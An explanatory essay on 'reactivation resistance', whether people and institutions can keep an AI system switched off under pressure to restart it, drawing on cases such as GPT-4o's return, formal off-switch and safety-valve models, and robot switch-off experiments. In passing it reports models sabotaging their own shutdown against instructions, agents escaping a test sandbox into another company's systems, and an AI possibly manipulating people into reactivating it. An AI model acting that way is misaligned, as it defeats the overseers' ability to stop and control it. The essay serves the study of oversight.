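# Reactivation Resistance: Can People Keep an AI System Shut Down Under Pressure to Restart It?

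## What keeping an AI system switched off involves

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from its ChatGPT app, including GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint about the launch. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could go on using it (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 13 August the model was back in the app, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI had been able to remove the model, but its users persuaded it to reverse the decision.

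Reactivation resistance is the ability of people and institutions to keep an AI system off when others press them to restart it. Ryan SangBaek Kim, founding director of the Ryan Research Institute in Paris and a research professor at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, introduced the term in early 2026 in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*. He defined it as "the human ability to keep a system offline once shutdown has become possible". The commentary, prompted by that February's dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, appeared on Springer Nature's community site, in a channel where researchers write about the background to their own papers. In Kim's account, people who design shutdowns want to know "whether a system can be stopped", while he asked "whether the human can sustain that stoppage" once the pressure to restart builds up.

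So far this is one commentator's term, with no established literature or accepted measure. Kim complained that researchers track the capabilities of AI systems closely but have "no comparable measurement for the human side". Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from work under other names, such as experiments on people who have to abandon a project, or histories of withdrawn medicines.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI model that hinders its own shutdown, whereas reactivation resistance depends on people. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports such sabotage in tests spanning thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in some cases up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Even a perfectly obedient model would stay off only if people were willing to leave it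 off.

Engineers and lawmakers have put most of their effort into making it possible to stop an AI system, and much less into what happens afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. It found binding requirements to stop in seven, and none with a complete account of when operation may resume.

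### What "off" can mean

A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Few people outside the leading AI companies have the weights of those companies' frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Most outside users reach these models through an app such as ChatGPT, or write software that sends requests through an API, the usual form of developer access. A shutdown normally cuts off one or more of these forms of access but leaves the weights in place.

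| Kind of shutdown | Who can still run the model | What a restart takes |
|---|---|---|
| Access suspended for everyone | The developer | Reopening access |
| Access restricted to some users | The developer and the permitted users | Widening the permission |
| Removed from an app, kept for developers | Anyone building on the API | Putting the model back on the app's menu |
| Never released | The developer and any testers it admits | A first release |
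| Weights deleted | Nobody, if no copy survives | Training a new model |

Restricting a model to some users can turn into withdrawing it from everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, as Perez recounts, so it withdrew both models entirely. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Mythos 5 had only ever gone to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, so most of the world had no access to it even before the order.

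Deletion, in the last row of the table, differs in kind from the other measures. Regulators can order a company to delete a model, and Perez lists such orders among the existing legal powers to stop AI systems. Unless a model is deleted, it stays intact on a server, and restarting it takes a decision and little engineering. Most AI shutdowns are therefore very easy to reverse, which is a good reason to worry about the people who decide whether to restart the systems.

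Switching off an AI system also depends on how many copies are running and who runs them. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay from around the end of 2023, describes what it would have taken to turn off GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI would have had to close ChatGPT and several APIs, and find any experimental copies its own staff were running, perhaps without a catalogue of them. Microsoft would also have had to shut down its own GPT-4 service, so OpenAI could have announced in good faith that the model was off while Microsoft was still selling it.

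### How systems come back

A full restart returns the system to everyone who had it before, often in stages. Anthropic restored access to its two models step by step. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July 2026, after the company had trained a classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. Perez calls this kind of staged return a structured reopening and notes that it is almost entirely missing from current rules on stopping AI.

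An exemption lets some users or uses continue while the shutdown formally stands. GPT-4o came back this way in August 2025, when only paying users could select it again, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Exemptions are easy to grant because each looks small, but enough of them amount to a restart that nobody has had to announce.

Sometimes a system stays off but another takes over its function. A customer who loses one company's model can buy another's. Kim wrote that the system in the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute "changed providers, changed networks, and continued operating", and counted this as a shutdown that failed to hold. That judgement is right if the shutdown was meant to end the use, but if the objection was to a defect in one model, a replacement without the defect may be what the shutdown was meant to bring about.

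The clearest case of an accidental restart is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posed as a teenage girl on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon worked out how to make it produce objectionable messages, and Microsoft turned it off sixteen hours after its release. About a week later, on 30 March, Tay was posting again. It sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported. The messages spread widely because each one mentioned Tay's own username, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and malfunction involving AI. Microsoft made the account private. It said that staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing and that the chatbot "remains offline while we make adjustments", according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016).

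There is no sign that anyone was pressing for Tay's return, so the episode provides little evidence about resistance to pressure. It does show a weakness in any shutdown for repairs, because engineers have to run a system to fix it, and a single mistake during that work could give the public access to it again.

Microsoft said that it would release Tay again "once it can make the bot safe", but the AI Incident Database records no public effort to do so. In December 2016 the company released a different chatbot, Zo, which the database describes as Tay's successor. A successor amounts to a restart if it brings back the same hazard, so keeping a system switched off includes checking its successors for that hazard, even if they have new names.

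### Where the pressure comes from

Kim wrote of "institutional, social, and psychological pressures". Replacing "social" with "professional" makes the division more useful, because social pressure is hard to isolate in real cases, while pressure from people's work is easy to find.

Institutional pressure comes from organisations, and from people with a stake in them, who lose money or power while the system is off. Second Thoughts illustrates this with the removal of a chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, and within days he had his job back. Senior employees had been about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would have collapsed without him. Second Thoughts predicts the same imbalance when people try to remove an AI system, because shareholders,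 staff and customers know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefit is a somewhat lower chance of some unknown disaster, spread across everyone on Earth.

A reader replied beneath the essay that this has the story backwards. On the reader's account people supported the board at first, on the assumption that Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when no actual reason emerged. The essay itself concedes that the board failed to present a compelling explanation. I think the reader is at least half right

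, since a stop without a stated reason gives its defenders nothing to argue with.

Professional pressure comes from people whose work depends on the system. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some ChatGPT users experienced the loss of GPT-4o mainly as a broken workflow. Kim had in mind users in more consequential roles, such as military analysts or officers whose routines and professional identity have formed around a tool. He suspected that such people start building a case for continued use before they have explicitly weighed the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse the Pentagon partly because he was not part of that daily routine.

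Psychological pressure can come from attachment. Altman wrote during the GPT-4o episode that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and Tom's Guide reported that this attachment made him uneasy. Kim expects resistance to weaken with time because his own surveys link habitual use to growing attachment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions in passing that people may be tempted to go on enjoying an AI system's benefits, which could happen even without attachment.

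In practice, one kind of pressure adds to another. When thousands of subscribers miss a chatbot, the psychological pull they feel becomes a commercial problem for the company.

### Four questions about any restart

Comparing cases requires knowing how long each system stayed off, what changed before it returned, who decided to bring it back, and whether anyone had resolved the original reason for the shutdown. Just counting the systems that came back would prove very little, because it would group Tay with Fable 5.

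The length of time a system has stayed off is the easiest measure to establish and the easiest to misread. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT, and said they had limited usage. A model that few people want can stay off for years without anybody having to resist pressure to restart it, so keeping a system off for a week under heavy pressure may be the greater achievement.

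Before an AI system is switched back on, the system may have changed, or the safeguards around it, or only the public mood. Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5 returned, while the visible change in the days before GPT-4o returned was in the volume of complaints.

The third question is who holds restart authority, meaning which person or body is entitled to lift the shutdown. OpenAI held it for GPT-4o and also bore the losses from each day the model was offline. Tay came back online without anyone deciding to restart it.

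The hardest thing to judge is whether the original reason for switching a system off still stands. A restart condition, which is a test fixed in advance that the system must pass before it returns, makes this easier. Microsoft's promise to make Tay safe first was a loose condition with no test attached. The question barely applies to GPT-4o, because OpenAI retired it as part of a product launch. Its return is evidence of how quickly users can reverse a decision, but it doesn't show that a company ignored a danger. For Fable 5, the new classifier dealt with the bypass that the government had pointed to. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes, so outsiders can't tell whether the bypass was its only concern.

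### When a restart is right

A restart is a failure only if the reason for the shutdown remains unresolved. Engineers may have repaired the fault, or the reason may have been mistaken from the start. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the reason was mistaken in the case of its own models. It said that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it could still have been right. Others also stood to benefit from the models, including cyber-defenders and drug developers.

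Stopping a system can also cause damage. Perez compares this with stopping older machines, where pressing an escalator's emergency button without cause can injure riders, and abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the simple case for an AI off switch assumes people can interrupt the dangerous activity without creating a greater hazard, and that this assumption may fail where the system supports essential services.

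Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who kept that agent off out of respect for the shutdown would be following an impostor's order. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defines the technical problem so that a system must shut down on request only in specified circumstances, because different circumstances call for different behaviour. What the people in charge of the switch should do also depends on the circumstances.

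The awkward cases are those in which the hazard remains but someone with authority decides that doing without the system is worse. That decision can be defensible, but it leaves the original reason for the shutdown unresolved. The person who makes it should have to say so, since a system restarted because people wanted it back needs very different precautions from one restarted after the hazard was fixed.

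## Theory: why a shutdown is harder to keep than to order

Formal work on AI shutdown has mostly studied how the machine behaves when somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad divides this work into research that treats machines that resist shutdown as a source of existential risk and research that tries to design machines that comply. The models usually include people only as an assumption about what the person at the switch will do.

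### The off-switch game

The best-known model has two players, a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot the aim of serving the human but left it unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The human's payoffs, which are also the robot's, look like this:

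| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. By waiting, the robot therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot could do by deciding alone. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

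*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, and its estimate of the value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

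Neth doubts that real machines would defer so reliably. A machine gains from asking only if it values information, and some rational agents do not, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case. Rob may also get the wrong answer, because Alice is lying or deceiving herself or because it misheard her. Suppose Rob is more confident and its estimate runs from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right. If more than about 1.2% of them are wrong, Rob does better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already accepted that deference depends on a competent human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

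In this model, repeatedly failing to keep systems off can also make them harder to turn off. If people often shut systems down and then change their minds, a machine that reasons like Rob has grounds to think that any given shutdown command is a mistake, and a small increase in that suspicion could lead it to ignore the command.

The game ends when the human presses the switch. The payoff is then zero and nobody moves again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model "a one-shot decision problem" and left play over time, and the effect of adding a second human, to later work. Adding more rounds would not by itself produce a restart, because a rational human who pressed the switch once would leave it pressed if U stayed the same. Something would have to change, such as the human's estimate of U, the circumstances that determine U, or the person making the decision. All of these can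 change after a real shutdown.

### Conitzer's safety valve

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes giving an AI system its own shutdown as its primary goal, with the useful work people want from it as a fallback. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, with the off button between the inner and the outer one. The designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that a system with any capability that would worry them can also escape and press the button. A weaker system can't reach the button, so it does the useful work instead.

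Conitzer then asks what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. He describes each AI system by a list of its capabilities, and assumes that for every dangerous list c there is a lower list a such that:

- (a) any system with capabilities a or above can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) people will at some point try out a system with capabilities b, somewhere between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
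- (c) that system will immediately break out and press the button;
- (d) people will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point.

His informal theorem is that, on these assumptions, nobody ever creates a system with dangerous capabilities. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody did create one. People would earlier have tried a weaker system that could escape the inner sandbox. That system would have pressed the button and people would have stopped there, so the dangerous system could not have been created.

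Assumptions (a) and (b) also require people to foresee the dangerous capabilities and move forward in small steps, but they can do both calmly, before anything has happened. Assumption (d) applies on the day a valuable system shuts down, when its makers have good reason to think that a slightly different version would keep working. Because the conclusion is that nobody will ever build the dangerous system, every developer has to maintain this restraint indefinitely, and a single lapse breaks the proof.

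Read strictly, (d) forbids only building something stronger, so people could still restart the system that stopped. But the same system under the same conditions would press the button again, so anyone who wants to resume the work has to make the button harder to reach. Conitzer asks whether people would take "the risk of turning it back on" with a tougher inner sandbox. He thinks it might make sense if they had first studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. Restarting without doing so would make the failsafe pointless, and he worries about an arms race over who will accept the bigger risk, with developers strengthening the inner sandbox each time the system gets out. The same temptation would arise with the autonomous shutdown procedures that Axios reported OpenAI wants, because loosening the trigger is likely to be the quickest way to resume profitable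 work after an automatic stop.

Two of Conitzer's other worries are relevant to restarts. A system might work well for so long that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way to shut down. In a footnote, he also considers a system sealed off from the world until after it shuts down, when people open the sandbox to read what it produced. The system could have designed that work to trick them into reactivating it, this time outside the sandbox, so some of the pressure to restart a system could come from the system itself, even while it is off.

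Kim gives a different account of the framework, which Conitzer presented at a conference in Paris in 2026. He lists four conditions: the system recognises danger, it values halting, the operator remains rational, and reactivation requires deliberate human judgment. The last two are not among the published assumptions, and Kim leaves out the gradual testing in (b) and the halt in (d). He may have been summarising the talk rather than the paper. Kim criticises the framework for assuming a stable human operator, but the published paper lists human restraint among the things that could fail. Part of his criticism still applies, because Conitzer asks whether people will hold back but does not examine whether months of using a system might change the judgment of the person who has to decide whether to restart it.

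### Plans that stop looking best

People can fail to keep an AI system shut down even when they agree on the goal and know all the facts. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the mechanism in economic policy, and the Nobel Prize (2004) summary of their work applies it mainly to tax rates and monetary policy. Their simplest example is a flood plain.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. Once houses are there, however, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never do this, but people know it will prefer to protect them once they have moved in, so they build houses and the army engineers build the levees. Economists call the government's original plan time inconsistent, meaning that it is best when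 made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

The general version has two periods. What people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, those earlier choices are fixed, so the policymaker picks whatever is best from there, and nothing makes the policymaker weigh how expectations of that decision shaped earlier behaviour. The decision will match the original plan only if those expectations had no effect on behaviour or the effect made no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even though their policymaker takes the entire future into account.

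Suppose a regulator announces that any AI system that fails a safety test will stay off until its developer fixes the fault. A hospital that uses one of these systems has to decide whether to keep paying staff who can do the work without it. If the managers expect the regulator to give in after a fortnight, they stop paying those staff. When the system fails its test, the hospital can't cope, and the regulator gives in because patients are waiting. If the managers had expected a long shutdown, they would have kept the staff, and the shutdown would have been easy to maintain. The belief that shutdowns don't last therefore helps to make users dependent on the system, and that dependence leads the regulator to end the shutdown.

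The regulator needs a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes the decision hard or impossible to reverse. Promising more loudly to be firm doesn't help, because nobody believes the promise. The model assumes that people look ahead, and many probably don't. A hospital that had never thought about a shutdown would be just as dependent on the system, and a tougher rule would not change its planning until its managers heard about it.

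### Costs that people can see

Some people lose a great deal from a shutdown, while the world gains a little safety. Second Thoughts adds several other reasons why individuals hesitate to turn a system off. The person in charge and everyone nearby have routines that depend on it. The reasons for leaving it on are familiar, while a reason to turn it off is new and confusing, and therefore easy to discount. A correct decision also doesn't produce evidence that it was correct. NASA's leaders had explicit warnings about cold weather before they launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and all aboard died. If they had delayed the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the warnings were right, and people would have questioned the delay.

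The essay also argues that people put off such decisions. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm developed, because moving it indoors would have delayed the schedule and the managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

These arguments are mostly about ordering a shutdown, and not all of them apply to keeping one in place. Delay works against ordering a shutdown, but once a system is off, postponing the decision leaves it off, so indecision protects the shutdown. The lack of proof becomes a bigger problem, however, because people lose more each week they go without the system, and if the shutdown is working, they see no examples of the harm it prevents.

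In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Oliver Sourbut traces the difficulty of turning off an AI system, which he calls "un-unpluggability", to six properties. The system may gain power too quickly for people to react, conceal where it is heading, have no single point of failure, defend itself, or spread. The sixth property is dependence, which does not require the system to be clever or hostile. Once valuable things depend on a system, removing it damages them, which gives the people who value them a reason to oppose the removal. Sourbut asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is supposed to be. He expected emotional dependence, together with what he considers misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems, to produce perhaps as much resistance as economic dependence. He also saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners.

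The visible losses from a shutdown can outlast people's sense of danger, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the harm that people perceive in a system starts at 100 on the day of the shutdown and falls by 20% a week as memories fade, while the loss from doing without the system stays at 10 a week on the same scale. If people restart the system when the perceived harm drops below the weekly loss, they will restart it in the eleventh week.

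| Assumption | When the restart comes |
|---|---|
| The cost stays at 10 | After about 10 weeks |
| The cost stays at 10, but perceived harm starts at 200 | After about 13 weeks |
| The cost grows by 5% a week | After about 8 weeks |
| Substitutes halve the cost every four weeks | After about 46 weeks |
| Substitutes halve the cost every three weeks | Never |

Doubling the initial alarm delays the restart by only three weeks. Substitutes delay it far longer because they reduce the burden of going without the system while the perceived harm of running it fades. If that burden halves every four weeks, it falls by about 16% a week, nearly as fast as the perceived harm, and the restart comes after almost a year. If it halves every three weeks, it falls faster than the perceived harm and the restart never comes. If anything like this holds outside the model, someone who wants a shutdown to last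 should spend less effort on frightening people and more on helping them manage without the system.

The model leaves out who bears the cost. A total cost of 10 spread across a million users might produce no campaign for a restart, while the same cost falling on one company would give it reason to hire lawyers. The model also assumes that the substitutes don't carry the same hazard, since adopting one that did would amount to a restart.

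### Asking the same question every month

Even if the perceived harm and the cost never change, a shutdown can eventually fail because people keep reopening the decision and sometimes get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for error by modeling a "noisily rational" human, who makes mistakes more often when little is at stake. The chance that this person lets an action proceed is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and β measures how error-prone the person is. A perfectly rational person has a β of zero. If a restart would do harm worth about three times β, the chance of mistakenly allowing it is about 5%.

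In the off-switch game, the human decides only once, but a real shutdown may be reviewed many times. Suppose an official reviews a ban every month, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly lifting it. The chance that the ban survives two years of reviews is 0.95^24, or about 29%, and more than half of such bans would be gone after 14 months. With quarterly reviews, 66% would still be in place after two years.

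If two officials must approve a restart, each independently having the same 5% chance of saying yes in a given month, the chance that both say yes that month is 0.25%. At that rate, 94% of bans survive two years.

Nearly all of that improvement depends on the two officials deciding independently. If the second official approves half the restarts the first approves, the monthly chance of a restart is 2.5% and only 54% of bans survive. If the second always follows the first, survival falls to 29%, the same as with one official. Two officials who read the same briefing and hear from the same lobbyists are likely to make the same mistakes. A second approval helps most when it comes from someone who has different information and loses nothing if the system stays off.

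Errors can also be linked over time. The 29% figure is based on a new 5% risk every month, as there might be if new ministers or lobbying campaigns kept arriving. If 5% of officials would approve a restart at any review and the other 95% never would, all the wrong approvals would happen at the first review and 95% of the bans would last indefinitely. Real reviews presumably fall between these two cases, so the 29% figure is better treated as a warning about frequent reviews than as a forecast.

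### When any one holder can restart

A rule that requires two signatures works only if nobody can restart the system without them. Once several organisations have their own copies of a model's weights, any one of them could restart it without the signatures. Suppose, again as an illustration, that ten organisations hold the weights and each has a 5% chance of restarting the model over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each organisation's chance would have to fall to about 0.5%.

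None of the ten has to be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one member wrongly sees a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic member, and larger groups tend to have more extreme optimists.

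If an action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the members' errors in estimating it, a single member would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four members the chance that at least one does is about half. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, as many others could have done. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

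Correlation weakens the two-signature rule, but here it reduces the risk. If ten holders always reach the same conclusion, their combined risk is 5%, the same as for one holder. Sharing evidence about the hazard should therefore help, unless it leads all ten to the same wrong answer.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act than they would be on their own judgment alone. They can set a higher bar. With normally distributed values and errors, each of two holders should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. They can also leave the decision to the group, for example through a majority vote, while remaining free to disagree with the result. As a precedent, the paper cites a moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed among themselves in mid-1974.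 It held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research. A voluntary stop can therefore hold, at least for some months and when there is a planned occasion to reconsider it.

Requiring everyone's consent for a restart creates the opposite error. Bostrom and colleagues show that the mathematics is the same when any one member can block a good action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If ten reviewers each had a 90% chance of approving a safe system, and decided independently, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also take seriously the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Someone who defies a shutdown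 could also be right, but in this model the person who acts is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits.

### Is reconsidering simply learning?

One could object that people ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good supports this objection. As Neth explains, Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, provided that the person maximises expected value, is certain to update beliefs by the rules of probability, and keeps the same options and preferences. On this view, each monthly review is a chance to learn, and a ban that can't survive review should be lifted.

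The objection weakens the illustrations, because the arithmetic doesn't show that lifting a ban is a mistake. If engineers were repairing 5% of the banned systems each month, having 29% of the bans left after two years would be a success. If weekly tests were finding the hazard 20% smaller than people had thought, a restart in the eleventh week would be right. Learning and forgetting can produce the same curve, so nobody can tell from the timing of a restart which one led to it.

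Whether reviewers are learning depends on what changed their estimate of the system's safety. A system that is off causes no accidents, so a quiet month is no evidence that it has become safe. A reviewer who is learning also carries earlier findings forward. If last month's review found a serious fault and nobody has touched the system since, the chance of approval this month should be close to zero, and a steady 5% suggests that the reviewers are starting afresh each time. The monthly procedure also favors a restart, because reviews continue after a refusal but end after an approval. Later reviews can correct a mistaken refusal, while the chance of a mistaken approval grows with each review. Continuing the reviews after a restart, with the power to shut the system down again, would remove much of that bias.

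The objection doesn't apply to time inconsistency, because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker already knows everything relevant and has nothing to learn. Good's theorem is about one person who is uncertain about the facts, and giving up an option in advance can't help that person. But a regulator faces companies that try to predict its future decisions and prepare for them, so giving up the option of an easy restart can change what those companies do today.

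People can commit to a rule in advance and still respond to evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that requires the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from one that specifies in advance how responses will vary with circumstances. A restart condition is the second kind of rule. Its drafters can take into account any test result they anticipate, while excluding the argument that the shutdown has become inconvenient. However, they can't write tests for hazards or remedies they haven't imagined.

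News about the harm a shutdown causes is harder to classify. If a shutdown turns out to disable an emergency service that no one knew was using the system, the regulator has learned something, and restarting the system for that service may be justified even though the hazard remains. If the regulator already knew about the service when it ordered the shutdown, it learns very little from the service's complaint.

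## Experiments: people who must switch off a machine or abandon a project

The formal models assume that people press the switch when they should, perhaps with some random error. Psychologists have studied people in roughly that position. In a few experiments, participants had to switch off a robot that asked them not to. In many more studies, they had to decide whether to invest more in a business that was losing money.

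### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had volunteers play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes alongside the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Before the game, the players read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. During the game, the robot suggested colours to try, giving some players good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

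Players received the order to switch off the robot by walkie-talkie. An experimenter in another room, who controlled everything the robot did, then made it beg to stay on. To switch it off, players had to turn a dial that gradually slowed the robot's speech, much like the computer HAL's in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nobody repeated the order or pressed the players to obey it. All the players switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others.

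| Robot's behaviour | Players | Average time to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, polite | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, polite | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions, insistent | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, insistent | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the delay came before people touched it or while they were deciding. Christoph Bartneck recalled in a KAZU radio report (2013) that people argued with the robot, telling it "I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!", and still did not switch it off right away.

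The groups were very small, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. They dropped 11 of their 49 participants, seven because a software fault had repeated the same puzzle several times. Hesitation times also varied widely within the slowest group, so one or two very hesitant people could have raised its average substantially. Because every robot begged, the experiment can't show how much difference the begging made.

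Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, directly tested the effect of a robot's begging. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of them and stuck to the task with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In half the sessions, Nao answered that it was scared of the dark and asked not to be switched off.

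Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. The gap is 28 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 13 to 42 points by a standard approximation, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Asked why they had left Nao on, eight of the 14 participants said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a choice, two were curious whether the robot would keep talking, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Some of the robot's apparent influence therefore came from people's uncertainty about what the experimenter wanted.

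Friendliness mattered less than the iCat results might suggest. Nao's chattiness had no detectable effect on whether people switched it off. Among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had met the chatty version took about 6 seconds and those who had met the businesslike version took about 14. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people were confused by a sudden show of fear from a machine that had shown no feelings, and needed time to make sense of it. People who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards. After ten minutes' acquaintance, liking a machine may make switching it off unpleasant without making it less likely, but this may not hold for the attachment some users form with a chatbot over months.

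Nao's objection slowed down participants who were enthusiastic about technology. Those with little enthusiasm for technology, or with strongly negative attitudes to robots, took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it objected. If this holds outside the laboratory, it is slightly worrying, because people who like technology are probably more likely to end up running AI systems.

### Orders and permissions

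People may be more likely to switch off a robot when they are ordered to than when they are only permitted to. All of Bartneck's participants obeyed the order, whereas almost a third of Horstmann's participants who heard the robot object left it on, having only been given permission to switch it off. The comparison is only suggestive because the robots and their pleas also differed, but Horstmann and colleagues describe two other experiments that support it. In one, Bartneck and other researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave it the maximum shock of 450 volts when the experimenter urged them on, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human. In the other, everyone who was told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

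A firm order seems to overcome most people's reluctance to harm a machine. This supports writing shutdown procedures as requirements rather than options. The finding is much less reassuring about restarts, because a manager can also order an operator to switch a system back on, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would find that order harder to obey.

Hesitation left Nao running, but when a system is already off, hesitating to restart it keeps it off. A system that is off also can't ask to be restarted, so the pressure must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the investment people have already made in it.

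### Staw's investment experiment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue a failing course because of what has already been put into it. The psychologist Barry Staw published the classic demonstration in 1976, using 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, set out the procedure, which goes like this:

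1. The participant reads about a company in financial trouble. It can give an extra $10 million to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products.
2. Half the participants choose the division themselves. The others learn that another financial officer has already chosen.
3. Five years pass in the story, and the participant sees the results. Either the chosen division has recovered while the other declined, or the chosen division has sunk further while the other improved.
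4. The participant now divides another $20 million between the two divisions in any way they like.

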